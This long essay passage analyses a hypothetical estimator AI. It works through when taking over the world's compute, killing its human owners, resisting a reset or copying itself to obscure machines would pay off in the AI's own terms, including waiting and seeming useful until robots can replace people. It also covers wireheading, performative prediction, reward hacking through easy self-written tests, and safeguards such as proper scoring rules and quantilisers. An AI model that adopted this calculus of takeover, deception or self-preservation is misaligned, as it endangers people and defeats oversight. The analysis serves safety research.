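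Waiting compares surprisingly well with seizing the hardware. If the world's stock kept tripling every year and the estimator kept its share of about 4%, the estimator would have as much hardware in a little under three years as the whole world had at the end of 2025. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found slightly slower growth in the chips that companies add each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate the wait would be nearly three and a half years. The growth may not last that long, because Epoch AI reckons that the industry's investment is already approaching a trillion dollars a year and that the leading labs can't keep up their pace unless the economy changes dramatically. If the tripling stopped after two years, the estimator's share would level off at about 7.8 million, and waiting would never yield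 as much hardware as a seizure.

The count covers only dedicated AI chips, while Piper's AI would seize all computing hardware. If adding every phone, laptop and office server doubled the total, seizing them too would narrow the margin by only another factor of 1.4.

These improvements can also be expressed as confidence. Suppose that after its year on the research half, the estimator is 99% sure of being within some fixed margin, and that luck in the sampling is its only source of doubt. Doubling the hardware would raise its confidence to about 99.97%, and renting 300,000 more would take it just past 99.99%. The estimator would then have reached, by requesting hardware and renting more, the confidence that a successful takeover was supposed to bring in the first example. Seizing everything could still take it almost to 100%, but if failure would put it back to 50%, the takeover would now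 need a better than 99.98% chance of success to be the better plan.

An estimator that wants the narrowest possible margin, and counts its progress in decimal places, would gain about two-thirds of a decimal place by taking every AI chip in the world. If it would lose one decimal place by failing, it should try when its chance of success is above 0.6. If it would lose six, it needs a chance of about 0.9. Both thresholds are lower than 0.98, but they still rule out any attempt that is more likely to fail than succeed.

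### Buying hardware or taking it

A few companies own most of the hardware, so the estimator wouldn't have to negotiate with many owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All but Meta are major cloud companies that rent machines to others, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute.

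The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the computing power used, so an estimator that rented as much as Google owns would have a margin only twice as wide as one that had taken everything. With the machines of all five companies, its margin would be 19% wider than if it had taken everything. Chinese companies own about 5% of the total. Adding their machines to the other 95% would narrow the margin by only about 2.5%, and taking them by force would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

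Anthropic's lease, which also includes part of a second data centre, costs up to $15 billion a year, or at most $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, renting the world's 20 million would cost about a trillion dollars a year. The real bill would be higher, because such a large buyer would push prices up. Rental prices had already risen about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely cause. Owners would also charge the most for the last machines, which do the work their customers value most. An AI able to overpower humanity could presumably earn a lot of money, but the machines it used to earn it wouldn't be working on the number.

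So buying is most attractive for the first few million chips, which bring most of the improvement. Force becomes more attractive for the rest, which are the hardest to buy but add the least improvement.

In a reply to critics, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a simple bargaining model. In a world with many superhuman AIs, those that share human values and those that don't might divide resources roughly in proportion to their numbers instead of fighting. An agent that dislikes risk would prefer, for example, a guaranteed half to a 50% chance of everything. The estimator isn't averse to risk itself, but each additional chip adds less precision than the last, which has the same effect. Half the world's chips would give it 71% of the precision it could get from all of them. If losing a fight meant getting nothing, fighting for all the chips would be better than a guaranteed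 half only if its chance of winning were above 71%.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that such bargains may not happen. The AIs might fight instead, or the ones with harmful goals might be more capable and so demand more. An estimator also has to be able to rely on the deal. A landlord can raise the rent or refuse to renew the lease, and a government can forbid the lease altogether. If the estimator thinks people will stop trading with it once they understand what it wants, it can't treat its half as guaranteed.

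### Whether it could win

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, makes the most direct case that an AI could win. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. He argues that AIs with ordinary human-level ability could do this because there would be so many of them, whereas earlier writers had usually imagined a single machine far cleverer than any person.

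Training an AI takes much more computing than running it. Karnofsky uses cost estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. He calculates that the hardware used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and each would have the skills of a highly paid specialist. They could earn money to pay for more copies and find ways to run more of them on the same machines. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks people would be right to worry about them even though they had no bodies on Earth.

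Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large enough population of them to find some way to protect itself. He also expects some warning signs but doubts that people would react in time, since civil wars and revolutions also give warning signs and still break out quickly.

The estimator can't count on the cooperation that Karnofsky's essay deliberately assumes, in which AIs all over the world want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it. Copies of the estimator would share its goal, so they could cooperate without quarrelling over which of them does the calculation. But an AI with a different goal would have no interest in the number and, if instrumental convergence is right, would want the same hardware for itself. Karnofsky dismisses the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, because they might side together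 against people. But the estimator would have trouble finding allies that understood its plan, since it intends to take every computer on Earth, including the ones they run on.

A 20% chance of an AI defeating humanity would be an emergency for everyone alive, but an estimator that needs a 98% chance would not act yet. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs also wait, mostly behaving well while their numbers and power grow, as a discontented population avoids doomed revolts until it sees a real opportunity. A high threshold may therefore delay an attempt without ruling it out. But the estimator's hardware and confidence would probably grow during the delay, which would raise the threshold further.

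Fear of retaliation might permanently deter the AI. States with conflicting aims often live in peace because each could badly hurt the other. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but reply that deterrence needs some balance of power, and that people may have no way to deter AIs vastly more powerful than they are. In the formula, such an AI would have a p close to 1, so the harm it would suffer from failure would hardly matter.

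### Whether it would kill the owners

An estimator that had taken the hardware would still have to decide what to do about people. They would want their computers back, and as long as they lived, they might switch the estimator off.

But the hardware depends on people. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts, roughly as much as 17 million American homes. People run the power stations, repair the lines, keep the cooling systems going and install the chips. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but weren't yet running, and an AI that couldn't do physical work would have needed people to install them.

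Chips also wear out. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about how many. Suppose it lasts five and the power stays on. An estimator that seized all 20 million H100-equivalents and killed everyone who could make more would get at most 100 million chip-years before stopping permanently. An estimator that kept its 4% share while the world's stock continued to triple every year would overtake that one's running total after about four years and three months, and would have done nearly twice as much calculation by the end of the fifth year. Even if growth stopped at once, an estimator that kept only its original 0.87 million H100-equivalents, with people replacing the chips as they failed, would pass 100 million chip-years after about 115 years. Piper's story sets no deadline, so the estimator has no obvious reason to mind the wait, provided that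 people let it keep running.

An estimator that left people alive could lose its hardware at any time. Whether killing them would be the better plan depends on whether they would shut it down before its hardware would fail without them. If the machines would last five years without maintenance, killing people would make sense only if they had more than about a one-in-five chance each year of switching it off. If the power would fail after a month, killing them would make sense only if they were likely to stop it within that month.

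People might well try to stop an AI that had openly taken every computer in the world, but they'd be much less likely to try to stop one that had asked for more machines and paid for them. The seizure would create most of the threat that killing people is supposed to remove, so the case for killing is strongest for an estimator that has already chosen the most hostile way of getting hardware.

The estimator would no longer need people once robots could maintain its hardware, run the power stations, and build chip factories and more robots. People would then only be a danger to it and a rival for electricity. Karnofsky expects people to put AIs in charge of large numbers of robots because it would be profitable. Until robots could do all this work, killing everyone would cut off the estimator's supply of hardware, so an estimator that intended to do it would have reason to wait and be useful,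 like Bostrom's calculator of pi, which cooperates only while cooperation yields more decimals.

### Wanting power and wanting it enough

*AI Survival Stories*, the paper that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne were defending, starts from a two-premise argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. For people to survive, at least one premise has to be false. The first could be false because the science is too hard or the world bans the research. The second could be false because powerful AIs' goals keep them from destroying people, or because people can reliably detect and disable the ones that would. The paper predicts that the goals of powerful AIs will conflict with human ones, partly because resources are scarce.

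One of their critics, Rory Svarc, replied that an AI may want power without wanting it strongly enough to cause extinction. States seek power all the time but don't usually wipe out their competitors, perhaps partly because they place at least a little value on the lives of people in other countries.

Even very slight concern for people would stop the estimator from killing them. Give complete certainty a value of 1 and complete ignorance a value of 0. In the first example, a successful takeover raises the estimator's confidence by 0.0099. If it also valued each human life at one billionth, killing eight billion people would lose it 8. The killing would be worthwhile only if it valued each life at less than about 1.2 trillionths. Premise 3, that the estimator values nothing else, is therefore one of the most important in the argument. On these figures, an AI that cared enormously about its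 number and only slightly about people would still leave them alive, though it might well take their computers. But if certainty is measured in log-odds, which have no upper limit, an estimator could in principle gain enough to outweigh any fixed value it placed on human life.

Cappelen and colleagues were sympathetic to Svarc's distinction and agreed that researchers are still investigating how strong the argument from instrumental convergence is. But they thought circumstances could make the desire for power more dangerous. AIs might live in hostile conditions, in which people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. An estimator in that position, shown in the third row of the threshold table, expects to reach only 70% confidence if it does nothing, so it can accept a 40% chance of success, whereas a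 better-treated one would need 98%. *AI Survival Stories* recommends that people try to create conditions in which AIs are content to coexist with them. For an estimator, that could mean a credible promise of a few more years on its machines.

A conflict could also end badly without killing everyone. *AI Survival Stories* counts it as a failure to survive if AIs become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices, and an estimator that took all the computers and kept a workforce to maintain them might bring about a similar outcome. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such an arrangement would be stable. If competition for resources gave AIs a reason to push people down to bare subsistence, they ask, wouldn't it also give them a reason to push people below it? The estimator would have a reason to feed the engineers who repair its computers, and whoever grows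 the engineers' food, until it had robots that could replace them.

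## Would the AI deceive itself, or make the number easier to know?

An estimator that values confidence might get it without more computers. It could alter its own memory to become certain of its answer. If the number describes something in the world, the estimator could also change the world until the number was easy to know. Either plan could take much less effort than a takeover. Whether the estimator would choose one depends on how its makers defined success, and Piper's phrase "high confidence" fits at least three definitions.

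| What counts as success | Cheapest way to succeed | Does more hardware help? |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence the estimator reports | Report "100%" | No |
| The confidence it holds internally | Change the stored probability to 1 | No |
| How well its answer and confidence match the truth | Calculate, if it can't change the truth | Often |

The visitor guessing the number of sweets at the village fair could improve the guess by counting a layer, but not by telling the stallholder "I'm 100% sure" or drinking enough to feel sure.

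If reported or internal confidence is all that counts, the estimator has no reason to take over anything. Suppose again that a successful takeover would make it 99.99% confident and a failed one would leave it at 50%. If it can reach 100% by editing its memory, a takeover would be as good only if its chance of success were (1 − 0.5)/(0.9999 − 0.5), which is slightly more than 1, so even a takeover that was sure to work would leave it less confident than the edit.

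### Scoring confidence against the truth

To reward accuracy, the makers need a way to score the estimator's confidence once they know the right answer. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better.

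Suppose the estimator is 80% sure that its answer is right. The table shows what it can expect from three different reports.

| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

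Exaggerating costs as much as false modesty. In general, if the estimator's real confidence is c and it reports q,

expected penalty = c(1 − c) + (q − c)²

The estimator can remove the second term by being honest. It can shrink the first term only by becoming more confident for good reason, which lowers the term from 0.16 at 80% confidence to 0.0099 at 99%. It therefore has a reason to calculate.

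Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave it 50% gets a penalty of 0.69, one who gave it 1% gets 4.6, and one who gave it 0% gets an infinite penalty.

These rules change the chance of success that makes a takeover worth attempting. In the first takeover example, it has to be above 96% under the Brier score and 92% under the logarithmic score. Both thresholds are much closer to the 98% for plain confidence than to the 50% for log-odds. The penalty can't fall below zero, so an estimator that is already 99% sure has little left to gain. The estimator that can reach only 70% before its makers replace it needs a 16% chance under the Brier score or 12% under the logarithmic score, compared with 40% under plain confidence.

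### The delusion box

Wireheading means raising the internal signal that measures success without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. In 1954, Olds and Milner did something like this to rats, using an electrode to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the idea to AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that increase a numerical reward. A program usually calculates that reward, so a system that seeks reward may have an incentive to change the program or its output. For example, an estimator whose goal was a good Brier score could overwrite the file containing the right answer with its own guess.

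Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would do this. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, through which all the agent's observations pass. The box initially leaves the observations unaltered, but the agent can program it to change them however it likes. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power that differ only in what they value.

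The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. At first, it can't be certain that the box exists. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects 0.5 without the box will start by the time it is about 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will start by the time it is about 91% sure. An agent that earns more without the box needs to be surer before using it, but exploration can make it sure enough.

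A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match some pattern, and it prefers to succeed sooner, so it will use the box if faking the pattern takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it will program the box to show something monotonous that it can predict perfectly. This agent resembles an estimator that values only its internal confidence, because both can become certain by shutting out whatever might surprise them.

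The fourth agent seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many theories of the world as it can. Observations it has written itself rule out nothing about the world beyond the box, so Ring and Orseau concluded that it would not consistently use the box, and that such an agent might therefore be the best design for a general AI. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, pointed out that their arguments fall short of complete proofs. Hibbard also objected that seeking knowledge is a very specialised goal, and looked for a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with any goals people might give them.

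### What a knowledge-seeking agent wants

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes the original design, an agent that needs no teacher to set it tasks because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The early versions sought observations they couldn't predict, which made pure noise a problem because nobody can predict it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, put one next to a tile that produced random signals. The agent stopped exploring and watched the tile indefinitely.

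Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by having the agent maximise the expected change in its beliefs. Suppose an agent can toss one of two coins. It knows the first is fair, while the second is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The early agent would toss the first coin because its result is more uncertain (1 bit, compared with 0.81 for the second), but it would learn nothing from that toss. The newer agent tosses the second coin, which gives it an average of 0.31 bits of information about whether that coin is fair. In the *AIXIjs* demonstration, the newer agent ignored the noisy tile.

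An estimator built on these lines would seek information about one number instead of the whole world, and it would gain nothing by faking its evidence. That makes it a better estimator but also a more dangerous one, because it could succeed only by learning more, and more hardware could help it do that. The theory doesn't fully cover Piper's AI, however, because the theory's agents have unlimited computing power. They would already know every digit of pi, so they are never unsure about mathematics and never need another computer.

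Daniel Dewey proposed a more general remedy in 2011, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. An ordinary reward-seeking agent judges a plan by how much reward it expects to receive. Dewey's agent, an "observation-utility maximiser", predicts each plan's outcome and judges it by the agent's current standard. Suppose the estimator could set its stored confidence to 1. An agent that values whatever confidence it will later have would favour doing so. Dewey's kind of agent would see no benefit, because it would predict that its answer would be no more likely to be right. *Embedded Agency* reports that reward-seeking agents keep working against each safeguard people devise against wireheading, but that Dewey's design removes the problem.

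An agent that has to learn what people value might also have an incentive to drug them into having values that are easier to satisfy. An estimator whose makers decide which answers are right could have a similar incentive to influence them.

### Would a self-deceived estimator be harmless?

An AI that has made itself certain could still be dangerous, because it could lose that certainty if someone restored its original program. Ring and Orseau examined this by allowing the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent either keeps its own code or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code is intact, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. A goal-seeking agent may look for a safe state in which to use its box, and Ring and Orseau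 mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach one.

The reward-seeking agent can watch for danger while it deludes itself, because the box can fake the reward and leave its other observations alone. The prediction-seeking agent can't do this so easily, because to predict everything perfectly it has to blind itself to the world, including to anyone coming to switch it off. If it watches for them, it will make mistakes in its predictions.

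If the estimator only has to be certain when it answers, it can edit its memory, answer and stop. If it has to stay certain, its makers are a threat, because they would soon want to repair an AI that declares itself 100% sure without doing any work. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that they reset it. It then has a 60% chance of still being certain after 10 years and an 8% chance after 50. If a successful takeover would remove the danger and a failed one would mean an immediate reset, an estimator that wants to be certain in 10 years should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 60%. One that wants to be certain in 50 years should try if its chance is above 8%. An estimator that cares about the distant future could therefore be dangerous even though it has given up estimating.

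That would be a different disaster from the one in Piper's story. Storing a probability of 1 takes almost no memory, so this estimator would use the world's computers only for protection, not for further calculation. It might also do better to copy itself quietly to a few obscure machines than to start a war its makers could win.

### Changing the number

If the number depends on events, an estimator that cares about accuracy has another shortcut, which is to change those events so that the number is easier to know. For example, births and deaths make any exact count of the people alive out of date before anyone can finish it. If everyone were dead, the count would be zero and stay there, and the estimator could be almost completely certain of it without doing any arithmetic.

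This would explain the deaths in the story better than the need for free hardware does, but it works for very few numbers. A small intervention is enough to settle some numbers, and killing everyone would then add a great deal of risk for almost no accuracy. For example, an estimator that had to forecast the price of bread in one shop could buy the shop and fix the price, and one that had to forecast tomorrow's temperature in an office could take control of the thermostat. No intervention can change other numbers, such as a digit of pi or last year's rainfall, although an estimator could still tamper with the rainfall records.

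The AI may not need to do anything beyond giving its answer. Forecasters have long known that a public prediction can change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such predictions, gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route, which then fills with traffic because so many drivers follow the advice. A prediction can also make itself come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies this in AI systems that only answer questions, called oracles. Its example is a set of invented companies whose profit, once a prediction is public, is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the figure predicted. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction and the oracle predicts 6, people believe the prediction and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. If the oracle predicts 10.5, the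 company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and the prediction is right.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict these profits but scored it only when nobody saw its prediction. Its error on the hidden predictions fell to zero. When its predictions were public, the error stayed well above zero, because the network was still predicting what the profits would have been if nobody had seen the prediction.

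In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon worked out when a public prediction can be correct. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with these results. If small changes in a published probability cause only small changes in the real one, at least one probability will still be right after publication. On a graph of the real probability against the published one, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, at a point mathematicians call a fixed point.

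There may be several self-fulfilling predictions, though. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder asking an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Either 10% or 90% would be correct if the oracle predicted it. An oracle that had to give one number would therefore be choosing the startup's chance of success for reasons that aren't part of the question. Heitzig suggests that it report a set of probabilities instead, chosen by a fixed rule that leaves it no discretion.

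Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem, because they are designed for forecasters who can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the prediction. The paper includes a formula for how the published probability affects the real probability of a run, which determines the expected Brier penalties.

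| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each is correct once readers have seen it. But the AI gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement isn't quite true, and it destroys a bank that would probably have survived a prediction of 10%. Under the logarithmic score, a prediction of about 97% gets the lowest penalty, and it makes a run about 94% likely.

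Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this defect in some situations, even when there is only one honest prediction. In their simulations with the quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score), the best-scoring predictions were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. They could design rules that kept the error as small as they liked for questions with two possible outcomes, provided the prediction's influence had a known limit. They proved that no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes, which include most questions about the value of a number.

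*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect events, but shows that these predictions are often undesirable. An AI that aims for accuracy can therefore still do harm with its answers.

### How language models learn to express confidence

The scores that developers use to train language models match different readings of the goal. The main early stage of training uses the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the lower the probability it gave to the piece that came next, the larger its penalty. This rewards accurate confidence about text that already exists, so the model can't improve its score by changing the outcome.

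Later training often scores whole answers. The simplest method gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model is only 10% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so it should always guess. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so this method doesn't reward making that confidence accurate. Deducting points for wrong answers removes the incentive to always guess. With a 3-point deduction, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

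A calibration reward scores the stated confidence as well. Calibration means that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It isn't enough to use the Brier penalty alone, because a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence in it and get a perfect score. Adding a point for a right answer closes this loophole. If a model states confidence q, its reward is then

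- 2q − q² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

A model that is 80% sure expects 0.64 points if it reports 80% and 0.60 if it reports 100%. The absurd answer now earns 0. An honest model with confidence c expects c² points, so it does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and working to become surer of it. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke had already described a family of rewards for oracles that includes this one.

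Language models can still be very confident and wrong. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls such errors delusions, after the psychiatric term for a belief held with extraordinary certainty despite the evidence against it. These models have learned to give some false answers a high probability, but they haven't arranged to deceive themselves, as the agents with the delusion box do.

The greater danger in Piper's scenario comes from scoring a model on what happens after people act on its answers, because the model can then improve its score by changing events. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor without ever rewarding it for the consequences of using its predictions. They acknowledge that someone could still build their predictor into a system that pursues goals.

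### The goal the story needs

For Piper's ending to follow, the estimator's goal must be an answer that matches the truth. It must also judge its plans by that goal in advance, as Dewey's agent does, or it could get a perfect score by tampering with the scoring. An estimator that did this would have no use for a delusion box. The number must also be one that the estimator can't change but can learn more about by calculating, such as the answer to a question in pure mathematics with no quick solution, which is the kind of question Minsky chose.

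## Would the AI stop if its goal were limited?

An AI that has to be as sure as possible of a number never finishes, because a little doubt always remains. The obvious fix is to tell it to reach 99% confidence, report the number and stop. For many numbers, it could do that on the machines it already has.

### The argument from remaining doubt

Bostrom doubted that limiting an AI's goal would be enough to make it stop. Danaher's review for IEET quotes his example of an AI that has to make a million paperclips. After making them, the AI counts a million. But its camera may be faulty or its memory false, and a sensible reasoner "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. So the AI keeps making paperclips in case it is short. It might also build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have gone wrong. According to *Superintelligence 12*, the same argument works for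 an AI that has to make only ten paperclips.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the argument in terms of expected utility in a 2017 talk, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagined the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The goal looks modest, since extra water earns nothing. But the program picks actions by their expected score, and

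expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(empty) = P(full)

If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket of water might make it 99.91% sure, because the cauldron could have a leak or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. The broom loses nothing by fetching another bucket, so it does.

Mickey would judge the same bucket differently because Soares gave him a longer list of scores, including −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. The bucket gains 0.0001 points, so for Mickey it is a mistake if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of flooding the workshop or more than a 1 in 10 billion chance of killing someone.

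Whether the argument applies to the estimator depends on how its makers build in the 99% target. If ordinary code halts the program when a stored figure reaches 0.99, the estimator stops there. But if its final goal is to have reached a well-founded 99%, its expected utility is the probability that it has done so. That probability stays below 1 because a bug or a misread question could mean that its confidence is unjustified. Even at 99.9999%, the estimator may therefore try to get more computers to check its work.

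The argument therefore holds for an agent that maximises the probability of having met its limit, as long as it can still raise that probability without penalty. It fails if the agent takes the first plan that is good enough, or if checking carries a penalty. Suppose success is worth 1, the estimator starts with 1% doubt, and each check halves the doubt but carries a penalty of 0.0001. The first check gains 0.005, so it is worth making. After six checks the doubt is about 0.016%, and a seventh would gain less than 0.0001, so the estimator stops.

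The risk of a failed takeover also discourages an attempt, but a goal that can be completed can remove this deterrent. An estimator that is halfway through its work has something to lose if its makers switch it off. Once it has handed in a good answer, a shutdown can't undo that success, so cf equals c0 in the earlier formula and any chance of a successful takeover is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

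With a series of limited tasks, the AI would again have something to lose if a takeover failed. Suppose it still has 1,000 estimates to deliver, each worth 1 if correct, and a takeover would raise its chance of getting each one right by a millionth. It would gain an expected 0.001 if the takeover succeeded and lose nearly 1,000 if it failed, so it should try only if the chance of failure were below about one in a million.

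### Limits on time and compute

A deadline deals with remaining doubt more directly. If the goal is to give the best answer by midnight, checking after midnight can't change whether the estimator achieved it. A deadline also rules out plans that take years, such as waiting for robots that can run the power stations. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons would make investing in infrastructure less attractive than working on the task itself.

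Before midnight, though, the estimator could still use every computer it could get. Its makers might therefore add a budget of one machine. If they enforced it from outside, like a quota on a cloud account, the estimator would have reason to get round it. Writing the budget into the goal is better, because an answer that used a second machine would then count for nothing. But the budget would be hard to define. The estimator might persuade a university to run the calculation and publish the result, or write a program that other people choose to run, and the goal would have to specify whether those machines count. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 12* proposed limits on energy, processing and physical space. One of them added that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still expected constraining the AI to be extremely difficult.

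Researchers have tried using short horizons to train language models, though not as the models' final goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes work by Farquhar and colleagues in which training ignores outcomes beyond a limited horizon and relies on an overseer's approval of each step. In one task, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Rewarding it for passing its own tests encourages it to make them easy. Under the short-sighted method, the model's reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them, and models trained this way avoided this kind of multi-step cheating. However, the overseer must be able to recognise a bad step, and a step towards a takeover might look like an ordinary request for hardware.

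### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to describe how people settle for an option that is good enough. A satisficing estimator would go through possible plans and take the first one it expected to give 99% confidence. If the first plan it considered was to run its program for another hour, and it expected that to be enough, it would do only that.

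But a takeover that brought 99.99% confidence would also pass the test. According to Danaher, Bostrom objects that an AI given a probability threshold might not choose a way of reaching it that people would find natural. If 1,000 plans pass and ten of them are hostile, an estimator that considers them in random order and takes the first has a 1% chance of choosing a hostile one. The danger depends on the search order, which the threshold does not specify. A satisficer might also build a maximiser, since a machine that pursues the goal as hard as possible is very likely to reach the threshold.

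*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models, but it sets the threshold on harmlessness and makes answers as helpful as possible within that limit. On one set of safety questions, its method beat the best existing method for balancing several aims by 22.3%, as judged by GPT-4. An estimator built this way would still maximise its confidence, so its safety would depend on whether a takeover scored as harmful.

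### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a way to control which of the good plans an AI chooses. Her design, the quantiliser, starts with a collection of ordinary plans, such as those a human researcher might come up with, each weighted by how likely the researcher is to choose it. The AI ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best 1% by weight and picks one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

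The safety of the design comes from a simple bound. The plans that the AI keeps have a total probability of 1%, so to make their probabilities add up to 1 it multiplies each by 100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general proof. If the AI keeps the best fraction q, then for any plan

chance that the quantiliser picks it ≤ (chance under the ordinary distribution)/q

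Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a human researcher would choose to seize the world's computers. The table shows what happens if that plan ranks highest.

| How the AI chooses | Greatest chance of picking the takeover |
|---|---|
| Imitates the researcher | 1 in a billion |
| Draws from the best 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| Draws from the best 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Draws from the best millionth | 1 in 1,000 |
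| Maximises | Certain |

The same factor applies to average harm. If the researcher's plans did $1 of damage on average, plans from the best 1% would do at most $100 on average. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe enough even if nobody has inspected the apple. Taylor showed that quantilising is the best of the methods with the same limit on harm.

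A limited goal makes a quantiliser safer still, because many plans then tie for first place. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantiliser so that tied plans share the probability in proportion to how common each one is. If 5% of ordinary plans reach the 99% target and all score the same, a quantiliser set to the best 1% draws from the whole 5%. Each of these plans then becomes only 20 times more likely, so the chance of the takeover is 1 in 50 million.

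The bound covers only a single choice. An estimator that drew a new plan a million times, with a one in ten million chance of a takeover each time, would have almost a 10% chance of drawing at least one takeover plan. Choosing step by step is worse. If a takeover needs five steps and the AI quantilises each one separately, the whole sequence could become 100^5, or 10 billion, times likelier, so even a baseline probability of one in a billion would put no useful limit on the risk. To keep the bound, the AI has to quantilise once, over complete plans. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

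The baseline must also be right, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution of plans would come from. If the plans came from an earlier AI that proposed a takeover one time in 1,000, the quantiliser could choose a takeover up to a tenth of the time. If they came only from a researcher, the quantiliser couldn't find anything the researcher would never have thought of, and finding such plans may be the reason somebody wanted a powerful AI.

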